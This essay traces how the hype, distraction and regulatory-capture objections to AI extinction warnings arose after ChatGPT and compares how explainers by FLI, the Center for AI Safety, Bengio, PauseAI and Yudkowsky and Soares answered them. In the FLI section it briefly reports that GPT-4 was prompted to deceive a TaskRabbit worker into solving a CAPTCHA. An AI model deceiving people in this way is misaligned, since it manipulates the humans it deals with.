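# Hype, distraction and regulatory capture: three objections to AI risk warnings and how explainers answered them

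## How three objections to AI risk warnings became standard after ChatGPT

Critics now regularly raise three objections to warnings that artificial intelligence could end humanity. They say the warnings are advertising for the companies that build AI, distract from the damage AI already does, or help large companies get the regulation they want. These objections took shape between November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, and the early summer of 2023. They have lasted because people have kept issuing the warnings. Jacob Coxon's post on the subject in September 2026 passed 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). A very similar post by Jan Leike, who was resigning from OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million.

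An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. In this debate it mostly means extinction, or people losing control of AI systems. Present harms are the damage AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud, misinformation and lost work. An explainer is a FAQ, question-and-answer site or introductory text written to persuade general readers that AI could be catastrophic.

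Before 2022, the objections that explainers answered were mostly about the technology. Readers would say that dangerous AI was too far off to worry about, or that somebody could just unplug it. A writer could answer both with claims about the pace of progress and the likely behavior of a capable machine. The newer objections are about the people giving the warnings: who funds them, who gets heard, and who gains. A reader can accept the reply about unplugging and still suspect that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warns of catastrophe because the warnings are good for business.

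The hype objection is that talk of AI catastrophe is, or works as, advertising for AI companies. The distraction objection is that such talk draws attention, money or laws away from present harms. The capture objection uses a term from the study of regulation. Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, and it can mean too much regulation, too little, or the wrong kind.

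### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

The first big public warning of the period was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The letter was dated 22 March 2023, according to Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*. FLI described AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" and asked all of them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months (quoted by Murray for the University of California). It warned of dangers ranging from propaganda and automated jobs to "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (quoted in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*).

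Neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed the pause letter, as did Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. Communications of the ACM, a computing society's magazine, noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had not signed. Musk's involvement still raised questions about motive. He had cofounded OpenAI and left it on poor terms, and his foundation gave FLI about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the institute's largest listed donor, as PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported.

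In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most current AI, left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks. On 3 May Fortune (2023) was already reporting a worry that hype about nonexistent superhuman machines was getting in the way of practical safeguards on existing products. In the same report Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, complained that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade at the company. That week the White House called in the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

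The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the second warning on 30 May 2023. Its single 22-word sentence called for making "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, including Altman, Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Goudarzi (2023) reported that day. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, also named Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Nobody from Meta signed, and neither did Musk this time.

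Those company names changed the argument, because the March warning had come mostly from people outside the leading labs who were asking the labs to stop, while the May warning came partly from the people running the labs, who had no plan to. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if the signers believed existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the industry leaders among them should "immediately shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments". Meyer had a simpler explanation for the signatures, which was that the sentence suited Altman and Amodei because it talked up the power of the technology and committed nobody to anything. Tech Policy Press noted that Altman had just suggested that the European Union's proposed AI rules, which dealt with present concerns such as privacy, copyright and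 police use, might force OpenAI out of Europe.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, read the same signatures the other way. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* repeated his description of the statement as a "coming out" for industry leaders who had been worried in private. We can't tell from the signatures which reading is right, because a frightened executive and a cynical one would both sign a sentence that committed them to nothing. The suspicion also fitted only some of the signers. Others included Hinton, who had just quit his job, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. McKibben told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

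### Hype

The hype objection was in print two months before the extinction statement. In *Afraid of AI?*, published on 31 March 2023, Los Angeles Times technology columnist Brian Merchant asked why a chief executive would keep going on stage to say how much his own product worried him. He answered that doomsaying "serves your marketing strategy". He argued that fear does not put customers off when the product is "the fearsome power that your service promises".

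Merchant said that frightening talk about AI pays in two ways. It makes ordinary users curious enough to try the service. It also works on managers, which matters more for revenue because OpenAI's money would come from deals with large companies. Merchant cited David Noble, a historian of industrial automation, who found that managers in the 1970s and 1980s bought machines largely because they feared their competitors would. He also thought OpenAI's conduct showed that it didn't believe its own warnings, since a company that truly thought its tool was so dangerous would not "slap it onto a search engine".

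Merchant's evidence was a handful of public remarks (Altman had said he was "a little bit scared"), OpenAI's commercial position, and a company working paper which estimated that about 19% of jobs would see at least half their tasks exposed to language models. The working paper fits his theory best, because a manager who reads it has a reason to buy OpenAI's products. It is less clear that a warning about human extinction gives a manager the same reason, but Merchant treated the two kinds of fear as one.

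The column spread quickly. In April Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of technology coverage, quoted it in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, and on 19 April Hendrix (2023) interviewed Merchant about it in *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?* Weiss-Blatt extended the charge beyond Altman, writing that he at least had products to sell, while the panic itself was the product for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had long warned about superintelligent AI, and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology.

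Meredith Whittaker worked at Google until 2019, when the company pushed her out, partly because she had organized staff against a Pentagon contract. By 2023 she was president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the encrypted messaging app. According to the AI Now Institute, which she advised, she mocked the extinction statement as tech leaders overpromising their product. Asked why everyone was suddenly discussing existential risk, she spoke of "ghost stories", in a reply that OODA Loop excerpted.

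The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff supplied the best-known comparison. He wrote that the people issuing these warnings are bluffing, like a street fighter who shouts "hold me back!" and counts on his friends to do it. Popular Science quoted the line against the May extinction statement, but the longer passage in CXOToday's *Advanced AI and Extinction Risk* shows that Rushkoff was writing about the pause letter. The comparison fits the pause letter rather badly, because the heads of the companies with something to restrain had mostly declined to sign it, and fits the May statement much better. But Rushkoff also told Popular Science that most of the people involved meant well.

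Some of this draws on an older idea, "criti-hype", a word that Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He meant criticism that "both needs and feeds the hype" about the technology it attacks, according to *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its sellers promise. For example, a campaigner who says that an app can control minds accepts the app maker's sales claim and adds only that such control is bad. The paper gives an example from the European Union's AI Act. Early drafts reflected worries about mass emotional manipulation by "emotion AI", software that purports to read feelings, until advocates turned attention to the harms the software was actually causing.

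Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, made much the same point about the pause letter within days. According to Fortune (2023), she said the letter seemed to feed the hype about AI while claiming to point out the dangers.

### Distraction

Bender had a particular reason to be annoyed, because FLI had cited her work. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, had criticized the rush to build ever larger language models. The paper contributed to Google's decision to fire Gebru, who then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

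The four answered FLI on 31 March 2023. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to mark synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They wrote in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* that the harms "are real and present and follow from the acts of people and corporations". Their complaint was about blame as well as timing, since talk of powerful digital minds shifts blame from the machine's owner to the machine. Mitchell made the point about timing to Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

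FLI's letter did address present harms, since its first questions were about propaganda and lost jobs. AI Snake Oil acknowledged this but objected that the letter got those risks wrong.

After Hinton's departure the objection spread through universities and journals. On 15 May Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, complained of science fiction "dressed up as science" and said that experts had been warning about AI's present risks for years. In June an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Nature and the Machines*, a rebuttal written the following month by Price and Connelly (2023), quotes the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Tech Policy Press directed readers to the harms already documented by DAIR and the Algorithmic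 Justice League, which the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded to expose bias in AI systems.

Most of these critics asserted that one worry crowds out another without explaining how. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried to explain it in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*. They first argue that a rogue superintelligence is very unlikely to cause extinction, because AI depends on people for power, chips and raw materials, and because people could step in at many points on the way to a fully automated economy. They then argue that attention and resources are limited. Governments pass only so many laws in a year, funders have to choose what to support, and academics have limited time. Public attention tends to concentrate on the same issues because people take cues from one another about what to attend to.

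They also argue that a law designed against superintelligence may be wrong for other problems. For instance, limits on releasing AI models openly might make sense to someone who fears an AI beyond human control, but they might also hinder transparency or efforts to prevent monopoly.

The essay is more moderate than its title. Richards and colleagues do not want research on existential risk to stop, and they accept that the subject may draw policymakers toward AI safety in general. They object to the May statement ranking it alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their argument depends heavily on its first step, that extinction is unlikely, because if extinction were fairly likely, the scarcity of laws and money would be a reason to spend more on preventing it. Company interest alone does not predict who took which side, since one of the four writers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president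 at Google, and the head of Google's AI division had signed the statement.

### Capture

The capture objection needed a policy proposal to criticize, and Altman provided one in May 2023 when he suggested, in Senate testimony and elsewhere, that the US government should license those it trusted to train advanced AI. The day after the extinction statement, a researcher explained the reasoning behind the objection in The Conversation. Almost everything needed to build something like ChatGPT was in published research, and free alternatives were coming. According to a memo said to have leaked from Google, neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", business jargon for a lasting defense against competitors. A licensing regime would create one. Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, had described licenses as "a kinda moat".

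The objection's most quoted word, "cartel", comes from "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published on 6 June. He warned that the regulation under discussion could produce "a cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors" safe from startups and open-source rivals, as *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (Meyer, 2023) reported the next day. Andreessen invests in startups, so he too had a financial stake in the outcome.

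Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and teacher of popular machine learning courses, made a different version of the argument at about the same time. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) wrote that he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction. He added that keeping AI from launching nuclear weapons would take regulators' time away from data privacy, transparency or antitrust rules, which would be "less convenient for tech companies". His argument combines the distraction and capture objections, because companies benefit when those rules are not passed.

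Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attacked the premise of the warnings, saying that AI doomism was becoming hard to tell from "an apocalyptic religion", a remark that Weiss-Blatt collected in April. He also held that AI models should be open because they would become public infrastructure. Anyone who believes both things will see licensing as a burden with no offsetting benefit, and will ask who gains from it. Meta, though a large company, was not among those the White House had invited in May.

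### Critics who want opposite things

On 5 June, the day before Andreessen's essay appeared, Malay Mail (2023) published an interview in which Whittaker also warned that the tech industry had too much influence over attempts to regulate AI. She looked to privacy law, labor organizing and demands from "the people who are most at risk of harm", whereas Andreessen wanted everyone to build AI as fast as they could. Meyer, who heard Whittaker speak in Berlin that week, noticed that the two partly agreed about the people warning of extinction but agreed on almost nothing else.

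Critics who raised these objections disagreed about regulation. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* called on government for a "full spectrum" of regulation grounded in people's rights. Gebru and her coauthors wanted rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor. Alex Hanna and Bender, in Scientific American, derided the voluntary promises that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023 as "toothless", and said that corporate labs were steering regulators toward imaginary scenarios. Weiss-Blatt, however, treated restriction as the danger, and one critic of the pause letter whom Fortune quoted in March called a government pause "anti-competitive". The first group uses "capture" to mean rules that are too weak or aimed at the wrong target, while the second uses it to mean rules so burdensome that only the largest companies can comply. A single law could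 hardly confirm both fears, and a reply that satisfies one group may well confirm the other's suspicions.

There was also some hostility between the AI ethics and AI safety communities, which began before ChatGPT became famous. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls a November 2022 talk in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then new to AI safety, said he had discovered that the two communities "despise each other". The hostility was never total, though. According to VentureBeat, Gebru and some Google DeepMind researchers signed a counter-statement on AI harms in 2023, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, shared it while saying that present harms and uncertain future hazards both deserved urgent attention.

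### Origin, use and effect

Each objection comes in three versions, and critics often move between them within a paragraph. One is an origin claim, that companies invented the warnings. The writer in The Conversation came close to making it with the phrase "commercial incentives to manufacture fear". The dates count against this claim. The same article mentions that Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence well before 2020, and New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* traces the ideas to LessWrong, the web forum he founded in 2009.

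A use claim is that companies exploit the warnings, whoever first made them. Merchant's column mostly makes this claim, as does the bioethicist Nancy Jecker, who remarks in University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* that technology leaders with financial stakes know that public fear of distant calamities can eclipse present harms. A use claim does not require anyone to be lying. New Lines observed that alarm about AI kept Musk's name in the press and added that he "might actually believe it". The evidence for or against a use claim is what companies tell customers and investors, and what they do when legislators take the warnings seriously.

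An effect claim does not depend on anyone's intentions. Bender's complaint that the pause letter added to the hype would stand even if every signer were sincere and no company had done anything, and so would the argument from scarcity in *Noema*. Effect claims are therefore the hardest to dismiss by vouching for someone's honesty. They are also claims about quantities, such as how much attention present harms received before and after the warnings, and the critics making them in the spring of 2023 had not measured any of these quantities.

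## What the explainers of 2023 to 2025 replied

People who took the danger seriously began answering these objections almost at once. The Future of Life Institute posted a list of questions and answers about its pause letter on 31 March 2023, the same day as Merchant's column and the Stochastic Parrots authors' statement. Explainers kept returning to hype and distraction over the next two and a half years, but none of the texts compared below answers the capture objection separately.

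### Hype as a question about the technology

FLI (2023) addressed whether its letter just fueled AI hype. It replied that AI systems could already compete with people at a wide variety of tasks, that many leading scientists thought far more general systems were achievable, and that no natural law prevented them. It added that it might be wrong.

FLI's second answer to the suspicion of hype was to point to what existing systems had already done. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model meant for designing drugs could also design new biochemical weapons. OpenAI had documented how a user could prompt GPT-4 to trick a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, into solving a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. Someone had also died by suicide after talking with a chatbot.

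All of this answers a reader who thinks AI is weaker than its makers claim, but not Bender, who could fairly have counted it as more of the hype she had complained about. FLI also pointed out that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had acknowledged the risks and called for regulation, but Merchant had used remarks of that kind as evidence.

Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter and the extinction statement, gave a similar answer in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* in June 2023. He wrote 22 questions for an imaginary doubter and answered them as someone who was worried. In the last question, the doubter asks whether all this is hype that serves "a clique of AI experts and a small group of companies", and adds that even GPT-4 isn't that impressive.

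Bengio mostly answered the part about GPT-4. He hoped that superhuman AI was decades away, but thought there was a real chance that researchers would find the missing pieces within ten years. He mentioned that more than 100 professors had signed the extinction statement. This partly answers the doubter's claim about a "small group of companies", but it is a weaker answer to the claim about a "clique of AI experts", since the doubter presumably means professors of AI. He ended by saying that policies against the danger must not "magnify an already unfair concentration of power", for example in a few companies. He gave no opinion on whether those companies were benefiting from the warnings.

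By 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, had published *Beyond the AI hype*, a question-and-answer guide for policymakers and their staff. Its six questions cover company valuations, test scores, basic mistakes, earlier technology bubbles, technical limits and timing, and the guide does not mention anyone's motives. In its answers, CFG cited Microsoft's AI revenue, which passed $10 billion in 2024, and an OpenAI employee's figure of a 99% fall in the price of using AI models over 18 months.

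CFG used the word in its ordinary sense, to mean that people are overselling something. Strong revenue does not count against Merchant's charge, and if anything he would have predicted it.

### Both problems at once

Explainers replied to the distraction objection more than to any other. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, included one version of it, "We have more immediate problems," in *Handling Common Reactions*, its advice for conversations with skeptics.

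FLI answered the distraction objection in the same list. It said that it was deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation, harm to workers and environmental damage, and that these and the future dangers were "not mutually exclusive challenges". It pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act, arms control for autonomous weapons, and action by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) against misleading claims about AI. Its support for the FTC is also relevant to the hype objection, because it put FLI on the side of an agency that pursues companies for overselling AI. FLI added that its letter was already helping with other problems, since UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had used it to press governments to move faster on AI ethics.

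The Center for AI Safety offered a reply on the day it released the extinction statement. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) calls it "crucial" to deal with the harm AI is already doing, and also asks for the foresight to deal with more advanced systems. This was a statement of good intentions, but about a week later the center became much more specific, publishing a one-page document that named three existing policy proposals it was willing to support.

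The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* acknowledges that two of its three proposals came from the AI Now Institute, which Whittaker advised. The first would establish legal liability so that a large developer could not use a standard disclaimer to pass responsibility to smaller firms that build on its model. The second would require scrutiny of general-purpose models throughout their development, including the data that went into them. The third came from the draft AI Act and would ensure that a human could override an automated decision.

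For each proposal, the Center for AI Safety named a present harm and a future harm that it could address. Rules about training data, for instance, might reduce bias, stop companies from profiting from copyrighted work without paying for it, and help prevent a system from learning the wrong goal. Of the replies to the distraction objection, this is the easiest to check, because a reader can look up each rule and see who supports it. But people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones could want the same rule for different reasons. The center also hoped that oversight of data would slow AI development.

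In the same week, the Center for AI Safety described these proposals from the AI ethics community in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* and said it hoped to build "a broad coalition" to deal with the whole range of problems.

The center's introduction for general readers has the most conventional version of the reply. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Risk* is a shorter companion to a research paper, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), and it ends with 12 questions, of which the seventh is about drowning out today's risks. The center answered that people can work on both, just as they research several diseases at once. (Medical researchers do compete for grants, of course.)

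The center also argued that the two kinds of risk are connected, because existing AI surveillance could one day help make a totalitarian government impossible to remove. It cited a report for the US Department of Defense, according to which about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. That figure is a reason to start work on future dangers soon, but it doesn't show whether doing so takes anything away from work on present ones.

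Bengio gave the fullest reply of 2023. His doubter objected that emphasis on existential risk would take attention away from current harms and from the "marginalized voices" who speak about them. Bengio called this "a very important point" and mentioned his earlier work on AI ethics, including the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI. He then asked whether we should ignore future rises in sea level because climate change is already causing droughts. He argued that regulators would need much the same tools for both problems, such as audits, oversight and tests for potential harm. He also treated bias and corporate power as early cases of the problem that worried him most, that we build systems, and companies around them, with goals that don't match what society needs.

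Beyond saying that the two concerns could coexist, Bengio wrote that media attention to existential risk was speeding up the political discussion of regulation and so "helping the cause of addressing current AI harms more than any other previous attempt". If he was right, the effect was the opposite of what the distraction objection claims. As evidence, he cited recent declarations by President Biden and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister.

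The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Sunak had shared the extinction statement and written that his government was "looking very carefully" at it. It also reported that the White House's research plan called for work on existential risk, only a few months after the press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI. These events show politicians taking extinction more seriously, but they don't show whether anyone did more about biased software as a result.

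On marginalized voices, Bengio said the discussions should include everyone. He did not say who would invite marginalized people, or what should happen if reporters kept calling the same few famous scientists.

### Granting the concern and keeping the priority

In 2024 the writers at AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site for newcomers, produced a series of answers to people who think the real danger lies elsewhere. The series begins with *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?* and goes on to deepfakes, unemployment, surveillance and bias. The writers generally grant that the problem is real, describe it (sometimes at length, with references), and then explain why the site concentrates on something else.

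The writers agree, for example, that AI might quickly replace most white-collar workers and that the transition could be brutal. They say they don't focus on unemployment because a superintelligence able to outcompete many of us for jobs "might also be able to kill us all".

Only the answer about bias addresses the charge that one concern harms the other. It repeats Bengio's question about droughts and sea levels. It adds that some research helps with both problems, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, and that the institutions that would make AI fair overlap somewhat with those that would make it safe. Humanity can address both problems, it says, "if it decides to prioritize them both". This answer and a slightly differently worded copy from October 2024, *Isn't the real concern with AI that it's biased?*, both end with the writers saying that they choose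 to concentrate on existential risk because they think superintelligence is imminent and the most important danger.

This reply is more candid than the others because the writers say which problem they put first. It also lets a critic respond that if humanity has to decide to prioritize both problems, it matters what people with the public's attention prioritize, and these writers have chosen one.

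The series also has almost nothing about who gains from the warnings. The writers consider the companies' interests only in the answer on surveillance, where they find them reassuring. They observe that Western companies controlled access to the best models in early 2024, and say these companies had an incentive not to work with totalitarian governments because doing so would provoke a public backlash.

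### Bengio finds an opponent

Bengio returned to the subject in July 2024, after a year of public debates and several months chairing an international scientific report on AI safety. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he replied to 13 groups of doubters, including people who think that talk of catastrophe hurts work on human rights. He wrote that people had asked him to stop talking about catastrophic risks because the subject would "suck all the air out of the room".

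He was less accommodating this time. Democracies have many discussions at once, he wrote, and it would be unusual to tell someone to stop talking about climate change for fear of harming the discussion of child labor. He said he would understand the request if those making it had a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible, but he thought they lacked one, and with stakes this high even an unlikely catastrophe deserved attention. He also questioned whether the danger was long-term, since credible people inside the leading AI companies thought human-level AI might be only a few years away, and treaties can take much longer than that.

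Bengio added the political argument that people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones both want government to protect the public, so their interests should converge. He called the quarrel between them "infighting". He wrote that opponents of regulation often have a financial or personal interest in racing ahead. He also said the technology lobby had "successfully deflected or watered down" laws in many countries, and that everyone who wanted strong regulation should unite against it.

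In 2023 Bengio had argued that a person could hold both concerns. Now he was saying that people who held either one should join forces against an opponent he named. A year earlier, the Center for AI Safety had hoped for a coalition based on shared policies, but had not mentioned a shared opponent.

In the 2024 essay, Bengio did not repeat his earlier claim that attention to extinction was helping with present harms more than anything before it. Near the start, he wrote instead that severe threats to democracy and human rights "deserve much more attention than they are currently getting". Both statements can be true, because attention might have grown and still be too small, but a critic who had doubted the earlier claim would probably feel encouraged by the change.

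### Who warned first, and who profits

Bengio's first FAQ and the Center for AI Safety's texts say very little about why companies join the warnings. PauseAI, a volunteer group that organizes protests for a halt to the most advanced AI development, addressed the question directly. A version of its *FAQ* from about late 2023 includes the question of whether AI companies are pushing the existential risk story "to manipulate us".

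PauseAI conceded that nobody can be certain of the companies' motives, but argued from a timeline that the companies had been reacting to other people's warnings and had waited as long as they could. According to that timeline, Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and others had been warning about AI since the early 2000s, and they "had no AI tech to push". The companies hardly mentioned the subject until May 2023, when Hinton left Google and protesters announced a demonstration outside OpenAI. OpenAI first wrote about existential risk later that month, and then people from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the extinction statement.

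Altman was an awkward case because he had written about the danger on his blog in 2015, before he helped found OpenAI. PauseAI answered that he had since gone quiet about it. When senators asked him about that blog post in May 2023, he talked about jobs and the economy.

PauseAI also argued that companies would rather their customers didn't worry about their products, and that admitting to a danger invites strict regulation. It asked whether OpenAI would dedicate 20% of its computing power to safety if it did not believe in the risks. PauseAI was therefore answering a use claim as well as an origin claim, and its view of what sells was the opposite of Merchant's.

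PauseAI left this reply almost unchanged for more than two years. In April 2026, its *FAQ* still had the same passage on manipulation, although PauseAI had edited other answers. The *FAQ* also still said that Google and Microsoft "have not yet publicly stated anything" about existential risk, a few paragraphs above a timeline showing that people from both companies had signed a statement about it.

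Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025, and put answers to common questions online. On the page *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they answered "No" and argued mainly that the motives of executives "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave". They wrote that whether chief executives are drumming up hype or trying to look responsible in front of lawmakers, you have to look at the technology to learn whether it is dangerous.

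They also gave a good deal of evidence about motives, though their argument, if it is right, doesn't depend on it. Researchers with "zero corporate incentives", themselves included, were warning against the race years before the companies existed. They had told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish, and had advised Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, against his push to make AI systems bigger.

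Yudkowsky and Soares listed people with no company to promote who were worried in 2025, including academics, the late Pope and members of Congress. They also listed Lina Khan, who as chair of the FTC in 2023 put the chance of AI killing everyone at maybe 15%, and called that the optimistic answer. Because the FTC's job includes policing monopolies, a reader who suspects that the warnings are a plot to entrench large companies might trust her more than most. Yudkowsky and Soares did not make that point, and cited her only as another person who thinks the danger is real.

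Yudkowsky and Soares made the plainest concession about company behavior of any of the explainers. They allowed that executives may be "eager to exploit discussions of danger" and that there is something to be said for treating the executives' statements with cynicism. They also wrote that whether talk of danger raises money can tell us a little about how far to trust the people doing the talking.

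They gave Altman as their example of a two-faced executive, citing the same Senate hearing that PauseAI used. In 2015 he had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. By their account, he left this out of his 2023 testimony and listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects, which are mostly present harms. If they described the testimony correctly, then when Altman asked Congress for a licensing system, he made his case with the problems that talk of extinction is supposed to crowd out.

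The journalist Garrison Lovely replied at much greater length in an article for his newsletter, Obsolete. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he thought some suspicion was fair. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* calls the conspiracy story "compelling", since the executives who warn about AI do seem to be doing everything they can to speed it up. Lovely also observed that critics on the left had popularized the argument and that the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance had since taken up versions of it.

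### The replies compared

The table gives each explainer's date, the objection it deals with and the kind of reply its writers gave.

| Explainer | Date | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | March 2023 | Hype | AI really is becoming powerful |
| FLI | March 2023 | Distraction | We can work on both problems at once |
| Center for AI Safety, policy document | June 2023 | Distraction | The same laws and institutions serve both |
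| Center for AI Safety, introduction for general readers | 2023 | Distraction | We can work on both at once; present and future risks are connected |
| Bengio, first FAQ | June 2023 | Distraction | We can work on both at once; the same institutions serve both; attention to one helps the other |
| Bengio, first FAQ | June 2023 | Hype, with company interests | Superhuman AI may be near; independent scientists agree; policy must not concentrate power |
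| PauseAI | About late 2023, unchanged in 2026 | Hype | The warnings are older than the companies' interest in them; companies gain more by playing down danger |
| *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?* and the rest of its series | 2024 | Distraction | We can work on both at once; the same institutions partly serve both; extinction still comes first |
| Bengio, second essay | July 2024 | Distraction | Democracies discuss many things at once; both camps want regulation and should unite against the technology lobby |
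| CFG | 2025 | Hype, in the sense of exaggeration | Progress and revenue are real |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | Hype | Motive does not bear on truth; the warnings are older than the companies; independent people agree; executives may exploit the danger |

The replies to the distraction objection changed mainly because Bengio changed his. On hype, the early explainers defended the claim that the technology was powerful, and PauseAI and then Yudkowsky and Soares addressed the companies' motives. The later writers were also much harsher about the companies. In 2023 FLI had written that lab leaders would like a pause but felt pressure to compete. Two years later, Yudkowsky and Soares were willing to suppose that lab leaders were liars, and argued only that AI could still be dangerous.

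### Capture without a question of its own

PauseAI came closest to asking about capture. Its list of questions includes why it protests against OpenAI and Google when both say they want regulation. A critic like Andreessen would answer with the capture objection. PauseAI instead applauded the companies for asking for regulation but objected that their proposals were too weak to prevent a catastrophe. It blamed competition for pushing companies to sacrifice safety and did not consider whether a company might want the rules for its own benefit.

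Bengio addressed regulatory capture within his answer on hype, where he gave one sentence to his worry about concentrated power. Elsewhere in the 2023 FAQ, he listed licensing, which critics were calling a moat, among the policies governments could apply to any dangerous technology. He also proposed putting the most powerful systems in the hands of international organizations that serve no single company or country. Under that arrangement, OpenAI would have no lucrative license to hold. But he presented the idea as the safest way to develop AI and didn't point out that it also answers the suspicion about profit.

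Bengio's 2024 essay deals mainly with the part of the capture objection that is about weak rules. He agreed with critics such as Whittaker when he complained that lobbyists had watered down laws. He said less in reply to those who, like Andreessen, feared a cartel. He wrote that few organizations could afford to train the most advanced systems anyway, and that governments could make those organizations share control with outsiders.

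The Center for AI Safety's introduction has no question about company motives, although the center advised that developers should have to prove minimal risk before releasing a model openly, a rule open to the same suspicion as licensing. The center does warn readers about "safetywashing", in which companies overstate their dedication to safety, so it knew that corporate publicity can mislead.

Questions about the explainers' own money are nearly as rare. PauseAI included "Who is paying you?" In the earlier version, it answered that it had received no significant funding, relied on volunteers and expected a grant soon. The later version links to a funding page. FLI's list has a question about who wrote the pause letter but none about who funds FLI, at a time when reporters were pointing to Musk's donations.

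None of these writers gave figures for press attention, funding of work on present harms, or lobbying. The Center for AI Safety reported that about 2% of papers at the top machine learning venues were relevant to safety. That figure compares safety research with all other machine learning research, so it can't show whether work on extinction displaced work on bias. Bengio didn't name any law that the technology lobby had weakened. The only evidence anyone offered that attention to one problem had helped with the other was FLI's remark about UNESCO and Bengio's about Biden and Sunak. Both remarks concern what officials said within weeks of a famous letter.

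People were still arguing in 2026 about where the warnings came from. Katja Grace, a researcher who founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, set out a year-by-year history in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*. One reader agreed that executives had obviously not invented the danger for publicity, but wrote "I can't immediately say no!" about whether they were using it for that purpose.

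In April of that year the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril published a version of the objection that is only about how AI companies use the warnings. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with the American cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to the science on smoking by asking for more research. He argued that AI companies protect themselves differently, by flooding the public with potential future risks. A timeline showing that the warnings began with Yudkowsky in the early 2000s does not answer that argument.

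## Whether the objections and replies hold as arguments

Critics and explainers wrote mostly for general readers and left out many steps of their arguments. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues tried to restore those steps for the distraction objection. They took the objection as it appeared in editorials, interviews and blog posts, wrote it out as premises and a conclusion, and asked whether each premise was true. They did not attribute this reconstruction to any particular critic.

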